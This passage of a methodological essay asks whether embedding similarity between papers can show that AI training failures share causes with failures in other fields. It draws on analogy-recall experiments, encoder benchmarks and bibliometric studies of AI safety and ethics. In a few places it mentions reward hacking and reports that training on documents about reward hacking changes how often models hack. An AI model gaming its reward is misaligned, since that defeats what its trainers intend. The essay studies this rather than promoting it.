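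The second step is weaker, because people who study the same thing often disagree about why it happens. Achille and colleagues blamed the damage from early blurred images on how networks learn, while Pawlak blamed most of it on the falling learning rate. The two papers share a topic, a method and much of their technical vocabulary, so an encoder would probably place them close together.

The third step can fail even when the explanations match. A computer that compared early writings on heat with writings on water would have found a real similarity, because physicists explained both as the flow of a conserved fluid. Physicists needed experiments on heat to learn that this explanation was wrong for heat.

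### What people recall and what they judge sound

People have a similar problem when they search their memories. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), students read a set of short stories and came back about a week later to read new ones. They wrote down any old story that a new one brought to mind. Other people rated how sound the match was between pairs of stories, meaning how well they could have predicted the second story from the first.

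In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses, because his arrows have no feathers. Karla gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the analogous story, a country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles. The neighbour offers to sell its computers to the attacker, which promises never to attack again. In the surface match, an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, but he later kills her with a bolt that carries them.

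The table gives the results of the second experiment. All the pairs shared individual events, such as an attack or a gift.

| Type of match | Similar characters and objects | Same causal plot | Soundness (1 to 5) | Similarity (1 to 5) | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall match | Yes | Yes | 4.41 | 4.50 | 56% |
| Analogy | No | Yes | 4.16 | 4.09 | 12% |
| Surface match | Yes | No | 2.70 | 3.40 | 53% |
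| Events only | No | No | 2.58 | 2.88 | 9% |

The soundness of a pair did not predict whether students would recall it (the correlation was 0.008). In a third experiment, stories that shared only their characters and objects prompted recall 17% of the time, compared with 7% for analogies. In a fourth experiment, students could use the plot to recognise the right match from several options, so they hadn't simply forgotten the plots.

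An older experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak shows the same failure in problem-solving. Only about 10% of people could work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding flesh. About 30% solved it after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort from several directions. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% solved it according to Gentner and colleagues, or about 90% according to Gentner and Smith (2012) in *Analogical Reasoning*.

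Psychologists disagree about how much recall depends on surface similarity. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) list several studies in which analogical similarity did affect what people remembered, but add that nobody had convincingly shown this for cases with little surface overlap. In the first experiment by Gentner and colleagues, a shared plot also raised recall, from 25% to 44%.

These results are a reason for caution about the analogies people already use for AI. Someone reading about reward hacking may think of schools because of words like "test", "score" and "cheating". The comparison can still be sound, but the fact that it came to mind is weak evidence that it is.

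Comparing two papers by the cosine of their embeddings resembles the first stage of the two-stage model of human recall in Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994). That stage reduces each memory to a list of numbers and compares the lists by a dot product, which takes little enough computation to do for everything in memory. The embedding comparison lacks the model's second stage, which takes the few best candidates and matches up their relations in detail.

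People who saw both stories side by side did much better. Their ratings of plain similarity correlated at 0.69 with the ratings of soundness. So a similarity measure needn't be superficial if it examines both texts together, as a language model can.

### When the wording misleads

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested encoders on texts where similar wording did not mean similar structure. They took 500 competition mathematics problems, each with an equivalent problem in different words in a collection of 117,088. The collection also contained decoys that kept a problem's wording but changed the mathematics. When the equivalents were most heavily disguised, neither of two widely used encoders ranked the true equivalent first for any problem, though they placed it in the top ten for 55% and 21% of the problems. In one case, a decoy that differed from the original only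 by a reversed inequality had a cosine similarity of 0.860 with it, while the true equivalent had 0.821.

The decoys make this a worst case, since real collections of papers don't contain a near-copy of every paper with the meaning changed. In the second test, which had no planted decoys, Rashid and Kellis gave three encoders 118 instructions for household tasks, such as heating something and putting it away, and had them search 336 records of a software agent doing such tasks. The right answer was any record of the same procedure with a different object and a different container. Choosing at random would put a right answer first 14.1% of the time, and the encoders did so 11.0%, 8.5% and 6.8% of the time. With so few instructions, the gap between 11.0% and 14.1% could easily be chance, but none of the encoders showed any sign of recognising the procedure. When records with the same object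 also counted, the encoders scored between 50% and 75%.

Language models did better. Rashid and Kellis had three of them choose the best match from each encoder's top ten, then calculated how much of the possible improvement they achieved. For example, if an encoder ranks the right answer first for 10% of problems and in the top ten for 90%, a language model that chooses the right answer for 50% has achieved half the possible improvement. The models achieved between 5% and 63% in mathematics and between 43% and 76% on the household tasks. The best model differed between the two tests. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from memory, since one model improved the ranking much more for problems from famous competitions. Two of the three models were small and cheap, so the best current ones may well do better.

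Results on stories are similar. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a system reads a plot summary and decides which of two others is closer to it in events, outcome and theme, ignoring names and settings. Guessing gives 50%. Counting shared words scored 56%, three encoders scored between 58.5% and 66.75%, and the small language model GPT-4o-mini scored 67%. The organisers had kept only the cases on which two language models disagreed, so these figures understate performance on ordinary stories. A single human judge was right only an estimated 78% of the time.

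Language models have improved at recognizing analogies. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 did worse than chance at picking out analogies between stories with different subjects, unless it was given solved examples first. The newer models that Rashid and Kellis tested improved on the encoders' ranking in every comparison.

### Likeness that cosine doesn't detect

Cosine similarity can also be low even when a model has learned a relational likeness. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for such likenesses inside language models. They made a vector for each of many concepts by averaging a model's internal activity on texts that expressed the concept and subtracting the average for texts that didn't. They then calculated the difference between the vectors for pairs of concepts, such as "icy water" and "boiling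 water", or 1 °C and 100 °C.

Corresponding steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07. Cowley and colleagues therefore compared the pattern of steps within each set. For example, the step from icy to boiling water might be more like the step from cold to hot water than like the step from cool to warm water, and they checked whether the same was true of the matching temperatures. They ranked all pairs of steps by similarity, once for water and once for temperature, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.62. Shuffling which word went with which temperature reduced the correlation to 0.31 on average.

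They also found matching patterns for three common metaphors, including argument as war, in which "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". They then compared professions, where doctor, patient and clinic correspond to lawyer, client and law firm, but only two of the ten pairs passed the test. Yet concepts from different professions had average cosines of 0.70 to 0.78, higher than for any of the metaphors. With only six roles per profession, the test may have been too weak to find a pattern that was there.

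A researcher could try the same method on "test score", "drilling" and "funding" in research on schools and "reward", "hacking" and "training update" in research on AI. But they would have to decide in advance which concept corresponds to which, and those correspondences are much of what the analogy claims. A match also wouldn't show that the two failures have the same causes. People have long talked about arguments as if they were battles, and a model trained on their writing can pick up that pattern whether or not arguments and battles work alike.

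### Where reading across literatures has worked

The best-known success came from the information scientist Don Swanson in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and their platelets likely to clump. Papers on fish oil reported that it reduced both blood thickness and clumping. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson put their findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

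In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a randomised trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. Among those with no underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't improve. The trial was small, but it supported a treatment Swanson had found by reading.

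Swanson's success shows that separate literatures can contain a useful connection nobody has noticed. It is weaker support for similarity scores, because Swanson's argument depended on the direction of each effect. If fish oil had made blood thicker, the papers would have used nearly the same words and an encoder might have given nearly the same score, but fish oil would have been a bad treatment for these patients. Swanson also had a causal chain that doctors could test, from fish oil to the blood and from the blood to the symptoms, which a similarity score doesn't provide.

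In 2017, Tom Hope and colleagues came closer to measuring similarity of mechanism. They had online workers mark which parts of product descriptions gave a product's purpose and which gave its mechanism, or how it worked. A neural network trained on these labels produced two vectors for each product, one for purpose and one for mechanism. A designer could then search for products with the same purpose but a different mechanism. People who saw these search results were more likely to come up with creative ideas than people who saw ordinary text search results. In 2018, Joel Chan and colleagues extended the approach to research papers, and later systems automated the marking.

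Separating the two vectors should help with the second of the three steps, because a paper's subject would no longer outweigh its explanation. Someone studying training failures would reverse the search and look for different subjects with the same mechanism. But Hope and colleagues judged their system by whether it gave people good ideas, and an idea can be good even if the two products work differently. The mechanism vector also represents what a text says about how something works. A bottle opener's designer knows how it works, so the description is usually reliable. A description is much less reliable for a failure that researchers are still trying to explain.

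### Predicting answers from the wording of questions

The most impressive results come from research on questionnaires. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the items in several workplace surveys were, using only their wording. These similarities explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in how strongly people's answers to the items correlated. More recently, Björn Hommel and Ruben Arslan trained a language model to predict such correlations. On new items, its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the real values for pairs of items, and 0.84 for pairs of scales, each made of several items.

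The wording of survey questions may itself produce the correlations it predicts, so its success in predicting facts about people may not mean that wording can also predict which failures share a cause. Someone who agrees that "I look forward to going to work" will probably also agree that "I enjoy my job", because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. A researcher who calls the first item "motivation" and the second "satisfaction" may report that motivated workers are more satisfied, but we would learn little from the result beyond how people understand English. Arnulf and colleagues raised this worry about their own field, where they could predict even the correlations between leadership and its supposed effects from the wording of the questions.

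This explanation must be incomplete, because their method worked poorly on a personality test. Whether talkative people are also anxious, for instance, depends on what people are like as well as on what "talkative" and "anxious" mean. But wording predicts answers well partly because people read the questions before answering. The wording of a paper about schools normally doesn't influence what happens when a company trains a model in this way.

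One exception arises because language models learn from text. Hu and colleagues found that training on documents about reward hacking can change how often models hack. The resemblance between the texts and a model's behaviour is then real, but the mechanism is imitation, whereas teachers drill their pupils for other reasons.

Hommel and Arslan trained their model on real correlations between people's answers, so its scores reflect more than general similarity of meaning. Their work suggests that an encoder trained on pairs of failures with known causes could be a better tool, if someone collected enough pairs.

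### How often would a high score be right?

If few pairs of failures share a mechanism, even a fairly good measure of text similarity would give most of its high scores to pairs that don't. Suppose we compare 10,000 pairs, each with one failure from AI and one from another field, and 2% of them share a mechanism. If the measure gives a high score to 80% of those pairs and 30% of the rest, only 160 of the 3,100 high-scoring pairs, or about 5%, would share a mechanism.

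| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a mechanism | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Do not | 2,940 | 6,860 | 9,800 |
| Total | 3,100 | 6,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,100 pairs with a high score, only 160 (about 5%) share a mechanism. A high score is some evidence of a shared mechanism, because it raises the probability from 2% to 5%, but a high-scoring pair still almost certainly doesn't share one.

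The same measure could be quite useful for deciding what to read. A researcher who picked pairs at random would have to study about 50 to find one that shares a mechanism, but only about 19 if they picked from pairs with high scores. However, they would miss the 40 pairs with low scores.

For a high score to be right half the time, the measure would have to give high scores to no more than about 1.6% of the pairs that don't share a mechanism, instead of 30%. Detecting more of the pairs that do share one would hardly help. Even if the measure gave all of them high scores, a high score would be right only 6% of the time if the 30% rate stayed the same.

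A starting probability much higher than 2% is reasonable for teaching to the test and reward hacking, because people had good reasons to compare them and didn't pick them at random from 10,000 pairs. If it is 30%, a high score raises it to 53%. But people tend to think of analogies that look alike on the surface, as the story experiments showed, so the pairs they choose will also tend to score high when they don't share a mechanism. If 60% of the chosen pairs without a shared mechanism score high, the probability rises only from 30% to 36%. If 80% do, it doesn't rise at all.

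### A study that could change the verdict

None of these percentages comes from data, because nobody has measured how often text similarity correctly indicates whether two failures share a mechanism. A good study would need pairs of failures whose causes researchers had established by experiment, without relying on resemblance between the failures. Some pairs could come from small models in which researchers produced the failures themselves and so know the causes.

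For every pair that shares a mechanism, the study would include a pair on the same topics that doesn't. Drilling in schools could be paired once with a model that hacks an incomplete reward and once with the agent that ran past the coin. Both AI cases are training failures, but the coin agent's reward was accurate, so only the first shares a cause with the school. If a measure scores the two pairs equally, it is detecting only the shared topic.

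The reports on each failure should have the same length and format, and their writers shouldn't know what the study is for. Each failure would also need three versions of its report: one that gives the true cause, one that gives a plausible false cause, and one that describes only what the researchers did and found. If two failures with different causes score as similar whenever their reports give the same explanation, the measure is detecting explanations, and the third step remains unsupported.

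The people who calculate the scores shouldn't know which pairs share a mechanism, and they should fix the cut-off for a high score in advance. It would also be worth copying two controls from Rashid and Kellis, who calculated exactly how well random choice would do and ran a simple count of shared words alongside the more sophisticated methods. Reordering the encoders' results by shared words made them worse or no better in mathematics, where the decoys had the misleading wording, but better on the household tasks. In the new study, such a count would show whether shared words are enough to identify the pairs that share a mechanism.

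The study would also have to be fairly large. If a measure makes no mistakes on n pairs that don't share a mechanism, its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 such pairs, that is 3%, and at that rate, a high score in the earlier example would be right only about 35% of the time. To show that a high score would be right at least half the time, the study would need about 185 such pairs with no mistakes.

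The last stage would use new pairs whose causes nobody knows yet. Researchers would take equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, again matched on topic, and try an intervention known to work in the source. They should also try one known to fail there, because some remedies, such as more training on good examples, might help with almost any failure. Critical periods show why this is informative, since Pawlak's remedy of resetting the learning rate shouldn't help a blocked pathway whose rival has already learned everything.

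Suppose that in 20 of 50 pairs with high scores, and in 5 of 50 with low scores, the right intervention works and the wrong one fails. Text similarity would then be evidence of a shared mechanism, at least for failures like the ones in the study. If the figures were 8 and 6, there would be little reason to use it this way. Until someone does such a study, a high score is a reason to read two literatures together, but it gives little reason to believe that their failures share a cause.

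### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

Maps of the literature are much better for answering questions about the literature itself, such as how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under control, while ethics researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination. Measuring the distance between them doesn't require inferring a cause in the world from the way people write, because the texts and their authors are the subject.

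In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 conference paper, Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, significantly more than when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

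They also report that the links between the communities depend on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of it reflects how a few people in any research network have many co-authors. The divide is also incomplete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work.

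Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the texts of 3,550 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. The average cosine similarity between safety and ethics abstracts has risen over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the ethics average. One of the two also read every title and abstract and sorted the papers by the risks they discuss. Papers in both fields discuss systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, while unfair decisions come up mainly in ethics papers and reward tampering mainly in safety papers.

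Some of the artefacts from the previous section could also affect this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the cosine partly because they take it to be unaffected by document length, but Liu and Shu found that some encoders score longer texts as more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent rise in similarity may come from AI writing tools that make prose more uniform. Their ethics papers all come from two conferences, while their safety papers come from an earlier review and from selected laboratories and researchers, so differences between venues may explain part of the distance between the fields. The hand-sorting is a useful check because a change in writing style wouldn't create a shared concern with benchmarks.

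Both studies can be right, because people can write about increasingly similar problems without working together. Co-authorship is the better measure of whether the communities collaborate, and the hand-sorted topics are better for finding problems they could work on together.
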